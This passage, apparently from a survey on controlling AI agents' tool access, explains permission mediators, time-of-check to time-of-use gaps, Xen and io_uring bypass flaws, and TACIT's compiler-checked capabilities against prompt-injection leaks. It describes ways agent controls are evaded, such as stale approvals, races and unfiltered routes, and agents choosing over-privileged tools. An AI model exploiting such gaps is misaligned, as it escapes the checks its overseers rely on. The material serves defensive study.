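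The permission function takes a call and its arguments and returns the permissions the call needs. The difference function takes a needed resource and a granted one and returns the part of the needed resource that the grant doesn't cover. AC4A starts with everything the call needs and subtracts each granted permission for the same action. It allows the call only if nothing is left. If an agent with permission to read June asks to read June and July, July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

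For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers any part the agent lacks permission for, and it repeats the check whenever the page or the permissions change. The file can use values from the page, because the same calendar grid may show June at one moment and July the next.

#### Evaluation and limits

The evaluation has two case studies, a noughts-and-crosses game with a protected history and a flight booking that used Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. In the flight booking, an agent with permission to read the June calendar couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights, but it couldn't book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and it needed another permission to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for both programming interfaces and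 web pages. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the studies demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure its resistance to attack or its effect on how often agents finish their tasks.

AC4A also relies on accurate mappings. If a permission function reports that a call reads January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Anyone can write a configuration for a website, but a redesign may break it, and parts of a page that match no entry stay visible. Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these configurations the most significant practical limitation. Covering a button may leave the same action available by other means, such as a keyboard shortcut, so it is safer to do the final check on the website's server.

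Some rules are hard to express in AC4A. It can't compare amounts, so allowing purchases under $200 would require a separate resource for them. Because permissions last until someone removes them and the usual "write" action includes deletion, an agent allowed to change one event could later delete another on the same day. Applications can define a separate delete action, and the shop should.

AC4A wouldn't solve the problem of free SQL either. The permission function would have to determine from a command's text which orders it affects. When it couldn't, the safe choice would be to require permission for the whole table, but then the mediator would refuse the legitimate clean-up too.

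### How much usefulness narrow tools cost

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measures how replacing a shell with typed tools affects agents' scores. It tests two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on two sets of simulated office work. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a software company, for which the researchers wrote 60 typed tools. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, with 20 typed tools. The paper also tests programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a program that can act only through the typed tools. The table shows the average scores, which include partial credit.

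| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9% | 45.3% | 41.1% | 39.8% |
| Programs over typed tools | 52.9% | 45.1% | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Shell | 69.4% | 67.1% | 48.5% | 44.6% |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | 47.2% | 45.5% |

The shell was also cheaper than typed tools throughout. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, tasks cost an average of $0.37 with the shell and $1.20 with typed tools. A shell lets the model combine many steps in one command, while typed tools require a separate call for each step.

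This is strong evidence that narrow tools can make agents less useful, at least for varied office work. The size of the loss is less certain, because it depends on how good the 60 tools were and because, as Mak and colleagues note, current models are trained to use a shell. The scores also measure only completed work and don't account for damage. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the operator can isolate it, and programs that call typed tools where security rules require a fixed list of operations.

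The shop can give its agent a shell inside the microVM to sort tickets and compare totals, and still allow only narrow changes to the database. The experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because its shell could reach the simulated company's services directly even when combined with typed tools, whereas the shop's shell would have to go through the mediator.

A system can also offer broad and narrow tools together and rely on the agent to choose the narrowest one that works. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested this on eight models in 544 scenarios. Labelling each tool with its level of privilege reduced the choice of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until the standard ones had failed. Adding an instruction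 to use the least privilege helped further, but even the best combination of model and prompt completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. A hostile agent could also ignore the labels.

Broad access also tends to go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a cloud security company's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. The unused permissions did nothing for the task, but a prompt injection could exploit them. But owners may switch off a mediator that often refuses legitimate requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers measure wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, and notes that the field has no agreed criteria for this.

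For the shop, the loss should be small, because the clean-up needs only two kinds of change. The mediator can accept free-form SQL for reading, through a database account that can't change anything or see payment details. A bad query could still slow the database down or reveal more about customers than the job requires. For changes, the mediator accepts only `archive_orders` and `delete_archived_orders`. If the owner wants an exception for warranty claims, the agent can find the affected orders, but a person has to extend the tool before the agent can act on them. Even the existing deletion tool needs careful checking, because the agent chooses the date, and an archived copy could change between the mediator's check and the deletion of the original.

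## Checking a single request

Suppose the shop's mediator confirms that order 4471 has an archived copy and then deletes the original. Between the two steps, staff could correct the order, leaving the copy out of date, or the customer could open a dispute about it. The interval between checking something and using it is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The check protects the order only if nothing it relied on can change during that interval.

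The owner now adds that orders with an open dispute must stay in the table. If 31 of the 12,400 old orders have one, the agent may delete 12,369. The mediator must preserve two invariants, conditions that must remain true after every permitted request. Every order removed from the table must have an exact copy in the archive, and every open dispute must refer to an order still in the table.

A sound check has five steps.

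1. Copy the request into memory that the requester can't change.
2. Parse the copy once, turning it into definite values such as a date, and refuse anything malformed or ambiguous.
3. Resolve each name to the actual object it refers to, such as an open file, a piece of memory or a database row.
4. Test the values and objects against the policy and the invariants, using their current state, and keep that state from changing until the action is complete.
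5. Act on the copied values and the resolved objects, without going back to the original request.

The first step matters most when the mediator and the requester share memory. For example, when a guest sends a network packet, Xen copies the packet's descriptor and header before applying filter rules, according to Barham and colleagues. The shop's agent sends its requests over a network, so it can't alter one that has already arrived.

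Parsing can still go wrong. Suppose the agent asks to delete orders from before 07/12/2019. The mediator reads the date as 12 July and approves the request, because all orders from before then are more than seven years old. If the mediator forwards the original text to a database that reads it as 7 December, the database may delete two months of orders that should have been kept. The mediator should accept only one date format and pass on the date it parsed.

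The test in step 4 has to cover the arguments as well as the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that hiding some tools from an agent doesn't limit what it can do with the others. The paper describes Progent, a system that checks the tool name and arguments of every call while the agent runs.

### What went wrong in system-call wrappers

Much of the evidence for these steps comes from system-call wrappers, which add a check in front of an existing kernel. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the problems he and his colleagues had building one called Janus. A module in the kernel paused each sensitive system call while a separate program decided whether to allow it. If the program approved, the call continued into the kernel as normal.

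The kernel then read the call's arguments again. A file name is stored in the calling program's memory, so another thread could replace an approved name with a forbidden one before this second read. Janus prevented this by copying such arguments into kernel memory and making the kernel use the copy. The copying code made up about a quarter of the module, which had fewer than 2,000 lines.

Janus also used its own code to work out which file a name referred to, and that code didn't handle some cases. For example, two programs can have different root directories, so the same name can refer to a different file for each. The developers replaced this code with a call to the kernel's own function, which removed several hundred lines from the part of Janus that applied the policy.

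Even a correctly resolved file name can later refer to a different file. A symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, and someone can change the link after the check. Garfinkel tried three increasingly strict rules to prevent this, and all of them failed. The last rule prohibited opening a file through a link but did not cover links among the directories leading to the file. One approach that works is to have a trusted proxy open the file safely for the program, much as Sandlock's supervisor makes network connections itself.

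Another mistake was to keep a separate record of the kernel's state. Janus recorded the type of each network connection when a program created it, but did not account for a system call that could assign the same number to a different connection. Several people reviewed the code without noticing the error, which remained for years until a rewrite. After that, Janus got the type from the kernel each time.

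Garfinkel also found that refusing a request can do harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and make a system call to give them up. If a sandbox refuses that call and the program doesn't check the result, the program keeps running with full rights. The shop has a similar problem if the mediator refuses to archive some orders and the agent deletes them anyway. The mediator therefore has to check the archive itself before it allows a deletion.

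Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, tested how much these gaps matter in practice. He got past protections in all three wrapper systems he attacked. Of the 23 Unix wrappers that came with one system, GSWTK, 16 had at least one vulnerability. Some attacks defeated access checks, while others made the audit log record something different from what the program had done. The wrappers Watson lists as safe relied on values a program can't change during a call, such as the system call's number.

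The gap in GSWTK often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, which is less than 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. The attacks still succeeded every time. Another system had a gap at least several times as long, but it was no easier to attack. Shortening the gap is therefore poor protection against someone who can run code on the same machine and try repeatedly.

Watson distinguishes syntactic races, in which the attacker changes the argument itself, from semantic races, in which the argument stays the same but its meaning changes. Copying the request prevents only syntactic races. A wrapper falls short of Anderson's reference monitor because, although it runs inside the kernel and sees every call, it can't hold the kernel's locks between its check and the kernel's use of the object. Watson recommends moving the check to where the kernel uses the object, so that one lock covers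 both the check and the use.

### The same gap in agents' tool calls

An agent can leave several seconds between calls, because the model has to read the result of one call before it writes the next. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as banking and office work. In 56 of them, a later call assumed that something an earlier call had read was still true. An automatic detector that used only the tools' descriptions caught 25% of the risky sequences in the reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.

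Lilienthal and Hong also merged risky pairs of calls into single tools, so that the model no longer had to run between them. In one set of tests, this reduced the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. That should prevent many accidents, but 0.07 seconds is still more than 10,000 times as long as the typical gap that Watson exploited in GSWTK. Watson's attacker had the advantage of running on the same machine as the target.

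Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was deciding what to do, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates could hit an advertisement that had just appeared over the intended button. Agents that referred to the button itself often avoided this, but that method didn't help when the button stayed the same and other facts, such as the price, changed. For example, a user might allow a purchase at up to $600, and the price might rise from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks "buy".

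Jiang and colleagues' remedy monitors the page and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. It leaves a gap of around a hundred milliseconds because the browser cannot freeze a page while checking it. The website's server could close the gap if the agent's request included the price limit, since the server could then check the price against the limit and complete the sale in one transaction.

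An approval can also go out of date. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent went on to do. In the other 5, the approval remained in force after a relevant fact had changed, for instance when someone had rewritten the approved script.

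Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval in the same indivisible step as the action. In one experiment, coding agents fixed a bug and tried to publish the result after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination were unchanged published all twelve results, while a service that also checked the permission published none. In separate speed tests, Santos-Grueiro's monitor took less than a millisecond longer on average than a direct authorization check, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

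The facts used to validate a request must also come from the same approval. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the owner approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. A mediator that checks these facts separately could find that the first approval is still live and that the second names the current version, and so allow a change to version 8 that nobody currently approves.

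In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, Shu (2026) measured what happens when a check covers only part of a request's context. Of the 10,302 proposed actions in the test, 4,403 became invalid between approval and execution.

| What the mediator checked at execution | Invalid actions it carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only the original approval | 100% |
| That the action was unchanged | 60.5% |
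| That the permissions and other conditions were unchanged | 39.0% |
| Both | 0% |

All four versions carried out every valid action. However, the test changed only things that the full check covered, so it didn't show how the system handles other changes. A mediator can keep a fact from changing only if its designer knew that the fact mattered. On a broader set of attacks from another group, Shu's system still carried out 25% of the invalid actions, since some of those attacks broke conditions that it didn't examine.

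### How Xen checks a page-table update

Xen's memory checks are a good example of mediation with precise invariants. Xen loads a guest's own page tables into the processor, so it has to check every change the guest requests. A bad entry could give the guest access to another guest's memory.

Memory consists of equal-sized frames, and a page table is itself a frame full of entries that point to other frames. On 64-bit machines the tables have four levels. An entry at level 4 points to a level 3 table and so on down to level 1, where entries point to ordinary data. Xen's *X86 Paravirtualised Memory Management* gives the rules that keep this structure safe:

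- Each frame has exactly one type at a time, such as "level 1 page table" or "writable".
- Xen counts how many uses depend on the frame's type, and the type can change only when this count is zero.
- The guest can have a writable mapping only to a frame of the writable type.

A page table can therefore never be writable by the guest, because its frame would need two types at once.

Suppose a guest uses frame 100 as a level 1 page table and also owns frame 230, which is free and has a count of zero. The guest asks Xen to change an entry in frame 100 to map frame 230 as writable.

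1. Xen confirms that the entry is in a frame whose type is "level 1 page table".
2. It confirms that the guest owns frame 230. (Guests can also share frames through a separate mechanism called grant tables.)
3. A writable mapping requires the writable type. Frame 230 has a count of zero, so Xen gives it that type and raises its count to 1.
4. Xen writes the new entry. If the old entry held a writable mapping to some other frame, that frame's count goes down by 1.

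Now suppose the guest requests a writable mapping to frame 100 itself. The guest owns the frame, so the ownership check passes. But the frame is a page table with a count above zero, so its type can't change to writable, and Xen rejects the request. Otherwise, the guest could write any entry into the table, including one that points to another guest's memory. Xen would allow a read-only mapping to frame 100, or a writable one once the guest had stopped using the frame as a page table and the count had fallen to zero.

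The right answer therefore depends on what the guest has already done, as it does for some agent tasks. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a job in which an agent may change either the code on a server or where the server's traffic goes, but may not put unreviewed code into public use. Either change is acceptable alone, but once the agent has made one, the mediator has to refuse the other unless someone has reviewed the code. A check of the final result would come too late, because both changes would already have taken effect.

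#### Pinning

A guest loads a different top-level page table whenever it switches from one program to another. Checking the whole tree of tables each time would be slow, so Xen lets the guest pin a table. Xen then checks every entry, working down through the levels, and adds one to the top table's count until the guest removes the pin. When the guest later loads the table, Xen only has to raise the count again.

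Guests usually pin a table as late as possible, so they can build it in ordinary writable memory without calling Xen for each entry. When they take the table apart, they unpin it early for the same reason. But unpinning doesn't make the frame writable if something else still uses it as a page table, because the count is still above zero.

Pinning is the kind of remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. It is safe here because the guest can't change a pinned table without going through Xen, which checks every new entry. Guests can submit many of these changes in one hypercall.

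#### One path without a check

These rules protect a machine only if every way of creating a mapping applies them. Xen's security advisory XSA-148, *x86* (2015), describes one that didn't. A level 2 entry normally points to a level 1 table, but it can also map a large block of memory directly. Under certain conditions, Xen skipped its check of level 2 entries, so a guest could create a writable mapping to a large block containing frames that Xen was supposed to keep read-only.

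A malicious administrator of a single guest could use this flaw to take control of the whole machine, even if the machine's owner hadn't enabled large mappings. The flaw existed for years, in every version from Xen 3.4 until the patch in October 2015. The type rules were correct, but one route to a protected resource avoided a check that the others went through, an error called incomplete mediation. Testing the ordinary route more thoroughly wouldn't have revealed it.

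### Nested paging

According to the advisory, machines running only hardware-virtualised guests were safe. These guests don't use the page-table checks above. Today they typically rely on nested paging, in which the processor translates each address twice. The guest's own tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. A second set of tables, which only the hypervisor can change, then translates that into the real physical address.

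Suppose a guest's table maps some address to frame 7, and the hypervisor's table maps the guest's frame 7 to real frame 230. The guest can change its own entry to any number without the hypervisor's approval. If the new number isn't in the hypervisor's table, the processor stops the access and passes control to the hypervisor. The guest can even make its own page tables writable. Whatever it writes there, it can reach only the frames that the hypervisor's table contains, so the hypervisor doesn't need to check the guest's entries.

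This makes page-table changes much faster for the guest, but looking up an address can take longer because the processor also has to translate the addresses of the guest's own tables. Processors reduce this delay by caching recent translations. The hypervisor still has to fill in its own table correctly and, when it takes back a frame, clear any cached translation that leads to it. But it no longer has to check every entry an untrusted guest writes, which is the step where XSA-148 arose.

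Most current hypervisors use nested paging, which works well for memory because a guest's limits are a list of frames. But it can't enforce a rule about how the guest uses those frames, such as one that forbids changing some data until a review is complete.

### Invariants and views in the shop

To protect the shop's orders, the mediator can check each deletion against the invariants, as Xen checks page-table updates. Alternatively, the database can give the agent a view that contains only the rows it may delete, as nested paging gives a guest virtual machine access to only its own memory frames.

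#### Checking the invariants

For the first method, the mediator's fixed command for `delete_archived_orders(before)` tests the invariants as well as the date:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders o
WHERE o.placed_on < :before
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM archive a
              WHERE a.order_id = o.id
                AND a.contents = to_jsonb(o))
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM disputes d
                  WHERE d.order_id = o.id
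                    AND d.status = 'open');
```

The first condition after the date requires the archived copy to match the whole order as it now stands, and the second excludes disputed orders.

Putting the conditions into the deletion command removes the long gap between two separate requests, but a short one remains. At PostgreSQL's default setting, the command uses the data from when it began, so it can miss a dispute that a customer opens while it runs. The mediator can prevent this by using the serializable setting, which makes the outcome the same as if the transactions had run one at a time. PostgreSQL cancels a transaction when it can't guarantee this. The website has to use the same setting when it opens a dispute, and so does any program that changes orders or the archive.

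The shop could also have a flaw like XSA-148. If the database automatically deletes a customer's orders along with the customer's account, a tool for closing accounts can remove disputed orders without calling `delete_archived_orders`. The owner can check these deletions too with a trigger, which is code that the database runs before it deletes any row. But PostgreSQL's `TRUNCATE` command empties a whole table without running deletion triggers, so no database account that the agent can use should have permission to run it.

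Comparing thousands of orders with their copies on every request may be slow. As with pinning, the mediator could compare each pair once and mark the copy as verified. The mark would be safe only if the database removed it whenever the order or the copy changed.

#### Confining the agent to a view

In the second method, the owner creates a database view, which behaves like a table but shows only rows that meet a condition. The view `deletable_orders` contains the orders that are more than seven years old, match their archived copies and have no open dispute. The agent sends its own SQL through a database account that can read and delete rows in this view but has no rights to the orders table.

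The agent can now get its command badly wrong without deleting a protected order, so nobody has to inspect the SQL to rule that out. If the agent reverses the date comparison, it deletes nothing, because the view contains no recent orders. If it leaves out the date, it deletes the 12,369 orders that the owner wanted to remove anyway.

The view has to be correct, and the owner should mark it as a security barrier. Without that mark, PostgreSQL may run a function in the agent's command on hidden rows before applying the view's condition, which could reveal the rows' contents. A view also doesn't solve the problem of simultaneous disputes. If the agent controlled its own transactions, it could choose an isolation level weaker than serializable.

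Views are best for rules about which rows an agent may touch. They are awkward for rules about amounts, such as a limit of 5,000 deletions a day, or about the order of events. They can also hide information the agent needs. An agent that can see only `deletable_orders` can't tell the owner which 31 orders were left behind, unless it also uses the separate read-only account.

The shop should combine the mediator and the view. The mediator keeps its narrow request and opens a serializable transaction, but it deletes from the view through the restricted account. This prevents a reversed comparison in the mediator's code from deleting recent orders, which was the main risk of moving the SQL into the mediator.

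If the database cancels the transaction, the mediator has to repeat the whole check, because the facts may have changed since the first attempt. On a busy website, a single transaction covering 12,369 orders could repeatedly conflict with other work. Transactions covering smaller groups of orders would conflict less often, but the mediator could then fail partway through, leaving some groups deleted and others not.

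## Checking requests that arrive in batches

Suppose the shop's programmer adds a request, `delete_archived_order(id)`, that deletes one order from the `deletable_orders` view. The agent can now leave out an order that staff want to keep, and a dispute blocks only the request that names the disputed order. But clearing the 12,400 old orders now takes 12,400 requests, each with its own round trip to the mediator.

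The agent can save most of that time by sending a batch, which is several requests handed to the mediator together:

> total time = (number of batches × cost per crossing) + (number of requests × cost per check)

If a crossing takes 20 ms, including the network and the start of a transaction, and a check takes 0.2 ms, an agent that sends 12,400 requests one at a time would need about 250 seconds, 248 for the crossings and 2.5 for the checks. Sending them in 25 batches of up to 500 would cut the crossings to half a second and leave the checks at 2.5, or about 3 seconds in total. A single batch of 12,400 would save only another half a second and would be more likely to conflict with other work on the database.

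Barham and colleagues also let Xen's guests group page-table updates to spread the overhead of entering the hypervisor across them. For example, Linux makes many updates when it duplicates a process's memory map, so under Xen it collects them and sends them together.

A crossing can take an agent far longer than 20 ms, because the model may have to write each request. At three seconds per call, 12,400 calls take more than ten hours. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can instead write a script that combines many tool calls. This uses fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, and makes the agent's tool use easier to audit.

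Batching doesn't make the checks faster. With 25 batches, they account for more than 80% of the time. Checking a condition once per batch could save time, but it is safe only if nothing can change the condition while the batch runs.

### Lists

Xen accepts lists of requests in two forms. The hypercall `mmu_update` takes a list of page-table changes, each giving the address of an entry and its new contents, and returns the number that succeeded. A `multicall` can mix different hypercalls in one list. Each multicall entry has its own result field in *xen.h*, the file that defines Xen's interface for guests (Fraser, 2004).

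The difference matters when only some requests succeed. Suppose the agent asks to delete all 12,400 orders and the mediator refuses the 31 with open disputes. If the mediator returns only the number 12,369, the agent can't tell which orders remain. If the mediator instead works in order and stops at the first refusal, a count does identify the failure, but one disputed order then blocks every request after it. The shop's mediator should return a result for each request, as a multicall does, and continue after a refusal.

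The agent may also lose its connection before the results arrive. It can safely repeat a deletion, because the order is either still there or already gone. Repeating a refund could pay the customer twice, so each refund request needs a unique number. The mediator records that number and rejects any later request that uses it.

Partial success is difficult for the mediator's programmers to handle too. The Xen Project published an advisory in 2020 on mistakes in resuming an interrupted copy, and another in 2021 on partially successful updates to the map of a guest's memory. Interruptions are hard to avoid because a guest could otherwise tie up a processor with one long list of calls, so Xen checks between multicall entries whether it should pause for other work.

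#### When one entry invalidates the next check

Requests in a batch can affect each other. For example, a guest might ask Xen to map the free frame 230 as writable and then to install it as a page table. Either change would be valid alone, but together they would let the guest write to a page table. Xen therefore has to check the second change against the frame's type and reference count after the first change.

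Xen got a similar case wrong in multicalls until 2017. Xen's security advisory XSA-213 describes how a guest could exploit the error:

1. The guest's kernel submits a multicall. Xen accepts it because the guest is in kernel mode, and only a guest's kernel may make hypercalls.
2. One entry is `iret`, which a guest's kernel uses to hand control to an application. It switches the guest to user mode.
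3. Xen continues with the next entry, a page-table operation. The code for that operation assumes that the guest is still in kernel mode.
4. A 64-bit guest typically has separate top-level page tables for the two modes, so the code may use the wrong one. This upsets Xen's count of how each frame is in use, and the guest may gain writable access to its own page tables.

A guest that can write its own page tables may be able to reach all of the machine's memory. The fault that allowed this was in every 64-bit version of Xen, but only 64-bit guests whose page tables Xen checks directly could exploit it. According to the advisory, a buggy guest could trigger it as well as a malicious one.

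Xen checked the caller's privilege only once, on entry, so a request in the batch could take the guest out of kernel mode and the requests after it would still run. Beulich's patch in *multicall* makes Xen check the guest's mode after every request and stop the batch if the guest has left kernel mode. Xen Project's *XSA-213* test puts `iret` before a harmless request for Xen's version number and checks that the batch ends before the second request runs.

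#### Choosing a rule for the shop

The shop could make the same mistake. Suppose the mediator also lets the agent discard a faulty archive copy, as long as the original order is still in the table. The agent sends a batch of two requests, first to discard the copy of order 4471 and then to delete the original. Both requests are valid when the batch arrives, because the order and its copy both exist. If the mediator checks the whole batch first and then carries it out without checking again, the order is lost from both the table and the archive.

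The table compares that approach with three safer ones. It also shows what happens to a batch of 500 deletions in which one order has an open dispute.

| Rule | Discard the copy, then delete the order | 500 deletions, one disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything, then act | Loses the order | Deletes 499 |
| Recheck before each entry | Discards the copy, refuses the deletion | Deletes 499 |
| Forbid entries that affect later checks | Refuses the mixed batch | Deletes 499 |
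| Treat the batch as all or nothing | Changes nothing | Deletes none |

Rechecking is the most generally useful rule, but the mediator has to recheck everything that an earlier entry could have changed, including facts about the requester. Forbidding certain entries is simpler if the designer can list them all. For example, the shop could accept deletions and discards only in separate batches. Separate batches wouldn't protect against changes by staff or other agents, so the mediator would still need the locks or serializable transactions that a single request needs.

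An all-or-nothing batch can permit useful work that the other rules refuse. Suppose an order is gone from the table and its archive copy is damaged. The agent wants to discard that copy and store a corrected one from a backup. Between the two steps, the order is in neither the table nor the archive, so a mediator that checks each step has to refuse the discard. A database can make both changes in one transaction, check the invariants at the end and undo both changes if any invariant fails. This doesn't work for effects outside the database, such as an email that the mediator has already sent.

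An all-or-nothing rule is unsuitable for the clean-up. The 31 disputed orders could be spread across all 25 batches, and then the mediator would delete nothing. Each deletion should instead be rechecked individually, which the database does automatically by applying the view's conditions when the deletion runs. The 500 deletions can still share a transaction. An order that is no longer in the view stays in the table, and the mediator reports that to the agent.

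### Shared queues

A requester can keep adding to a shared queue while the mediator works, whereas a list is complete when the mediator receives it. Xen's guests exchange disk and network data through circular queues in shared memory, which Barham and colleagues call asynchronous I/O rings. A ring works much like a microVM's virtqueue, and one notification can cover many entries.

The mediator has to copy each entry before checking it, as with any request in shared memory. Programmers still get this wrong. In January 2026, the Xen Project published an advisory on time-of-check to time-of-use faults in how a program called varstored handled guest memory.

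#### How io_uring avoided system-call filters

Linux has offered programs a similar queue, io_uring, since 2019. A program writes operations such as "open this file" or "create a network socket" into a submission queue and reads the results from a completion queue. One system call can submit many operations, and in one mode the kernel polls the queue, so the program can submit operations without a system call.

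This created a gap in seccomp, the Linux mechanism that runs a filter on each system call. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, explains that most of the information a filter needs is in the submission queue, where seccomp can't examine it. If a sandbox refuses the system call that creates a socket but allows io_uring, a program inside can put the same operation in the queue, and seccomp never checks it. Software such as container runtimes had only one safe choice, which was to block the system call that sets up io_uring and so disable the whole feature.

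Google restricted io_uring in 2023 because researchers were repeatedly exploiting flaws in it. Google pays researchers for working attacks on the Linux kernel. Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, and that it had paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used an io_uring flaw. These figures show that skilled attackers found io_uring a productive target, but they don't measure its share of all kernel flaws, because researchers choose where to look.

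Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, and made it unreachable to Android apps, according to *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023). Google was also considering disabling io_uring by default in GKE Autopilot, a service that runs customers' containers. It regarded io_uring as safe only for trusted components.

#### Filtering each operation

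Developers had discussed more selective controls since at least 2020. Stefano (2020) expected them to handle cases difficult for seccomp, such as applying different limits to two queues in the same program. Another participant suggested running a filter whenever the kernel reads an entry from the queue. Linux adopted only a simpler control, which could allow or forbid each type of operation but couldn't inspect an operation's details.

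Torvalds merged Axboe's more detailed filters in February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*. For each operation that has a small filter, the kernel now copies the data that the filter examines into its own memory, then runs the filter. Child processes inherit filters that apply to a whole process, and can add restrictions but not remove them.

The filters can still check only part of a request. The fields listed in liburing's manual page, *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, include the type and protocol of a new socket and the flags and access mode for opening a file, but not the file's name or the address a program connects to. A filter can therefore prevent an agent from opening any file for writing, but can't restrict the agent to one directory. Landlock can, because the kernel applies Landlock's rules when it opens the file, however the request arrived.

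By default, the kernel also allows any operation that has no filter, unless the sandbox sets an option to refuse such operations. A new process-wide filter doesn't affect queues that the process has already created, so a sandbox should install its filters before it starts the agent. If the agent doesn't need io_uring, disabling it is still simpler and also protects against its undiscovered flaws.

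### Programs

A requester can also submit a program, which can make decisions and repeat steps without crossing the privilege boundary again. Exokernels let applications download small functions into the kernel. Linux does something similar with eBPF, whose programs run inside the kernel in response to events such as the arrival of a network packet. A bad program could damage the whole machine, so the kernel's verifier examines each one before it can run.

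The verifier follows the program's possible paths and tracks what each value could be. Suppose a program reads a one-byte number from a packet and uses it to select an item from an array of 16. The number could be anything from 0 to 255, so the verifier rejects the program, even if every packet in practice contains a number below 16. If the programmer adds a test that the number is below 16, it must be between 0 and 15 on the path that uses the array, so the verifier accepts that access. The verifier also rejects programs that might never finish or that call kernel functions they aren't allowed to use.

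This has three main limits:

- **Safe programs that it rejects.** The verifier accepts only what it can prove within a fixed amount of work. It gives up after examining a million instructions along the program's paths.
- **Mistakes in the verifier.** In 2020, researchers found that it miscalculated the possible range of some values (CVE-2020-8835). An attacker could use this to get a program accepted that read and wrote kernel memory outside its bounds. Many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs.
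- **Programs that are safe but wrong.** The verifier can show that a packet filter stays within its memory and finishes, but not that it blocks the right packets.

Axboe's io_uring filters use classic BPF, an older and much simpler language, partly because containers often restrict eBPF.

### Checking an agent's script

Similarly, when an agent submits a script, the mediator can check the whole script before running it, check each call as it happens, or do both.

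Checking a script before running it can prevent a bad script from having any effect, and can reveal how the script combines calls. But the check can't predict whether a customer will open a dispute while the script is running. No checker can correctly predict the behaviour of every program in an ordinary programming language, so a checker has to reject some safe scripts or restrict what scripts may contain.

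Checking each call uses the real arguments and the current state, but it may refuse the 300th call after 299 have taken effect. It can also miss a dangerous combination of calls. Odersky and colleagues point out that an agent allowed both to read a secret and to send data could leak the secret through two permitted steps.

#### Capabilities that the compiler tracks

Odersky and colleagues built a system called TACIT that does both kinds of checking. The agent writes its script in the programming language Scala 3 and submits it as a tool call. A compiler checks the script, which runs only if it passes. The script can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

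Within a script, a capability is an ordinary value, such as an object that represents a file. Code can write to the file only if it has that object. With a feature called capture checking, Scala's compiler can record in a value's type which capabilities the value can use. *LACUNA* (2026) uses capture checking for code that agents insert into existing programs, and describes a function's type as a static whitelist of what the function may invoke.

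TACIT uses this to protect secret files. It wraps their contents in a type called `Classified`, and a script can process the contents only with functions that use no capabilities at all:

```scala
val key = readClassified("key.txt")
key.map(text => text.length)        // accepted
key.map(text => out.write(text))    // rejected: uses the file "out"
```

The accepted line calculates a length, and the result stays wrapped. The compiler rejects a script that contains the last line, because the function in that line uses the capability `out`. A system that checked calls one at a time would need some other way to detect that the text written to `out` came from a secret.

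If the script prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents on a separate terminal, but the agent sees only asterisks. The agent can also send a secret document to a trusted local model. That model's answer is also wrapped, so the agent can save a summary without reading it.

Some checks have to wait until the script runs. To use files, a script requests access to one directory and receives a capability that the compiler confines to a marked block of code. But the script may calculate file names as it runs, so the library checks at run time that each file is inside the permitted directory.

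The compiler's guarantee would fail if a script could treat a value of one type as another. Scripts must therefore use a restricted version of Scala that excludes unchecked type conversions and the features that let a program inspect and alter itself. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) extends capture checking to whole kinds of capability and includes a computer-checked proof that its version of the type system is sound. That proof covers a mathematical model of the language, so the compiler could still have bugs.

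#### What the experiments found

The security experiment used a software project with a folder of secrets, such as passwords and internal documents. Odersky and colleagues paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. That made 131 trials for each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. They ran every trial twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with the secrets as plain text.

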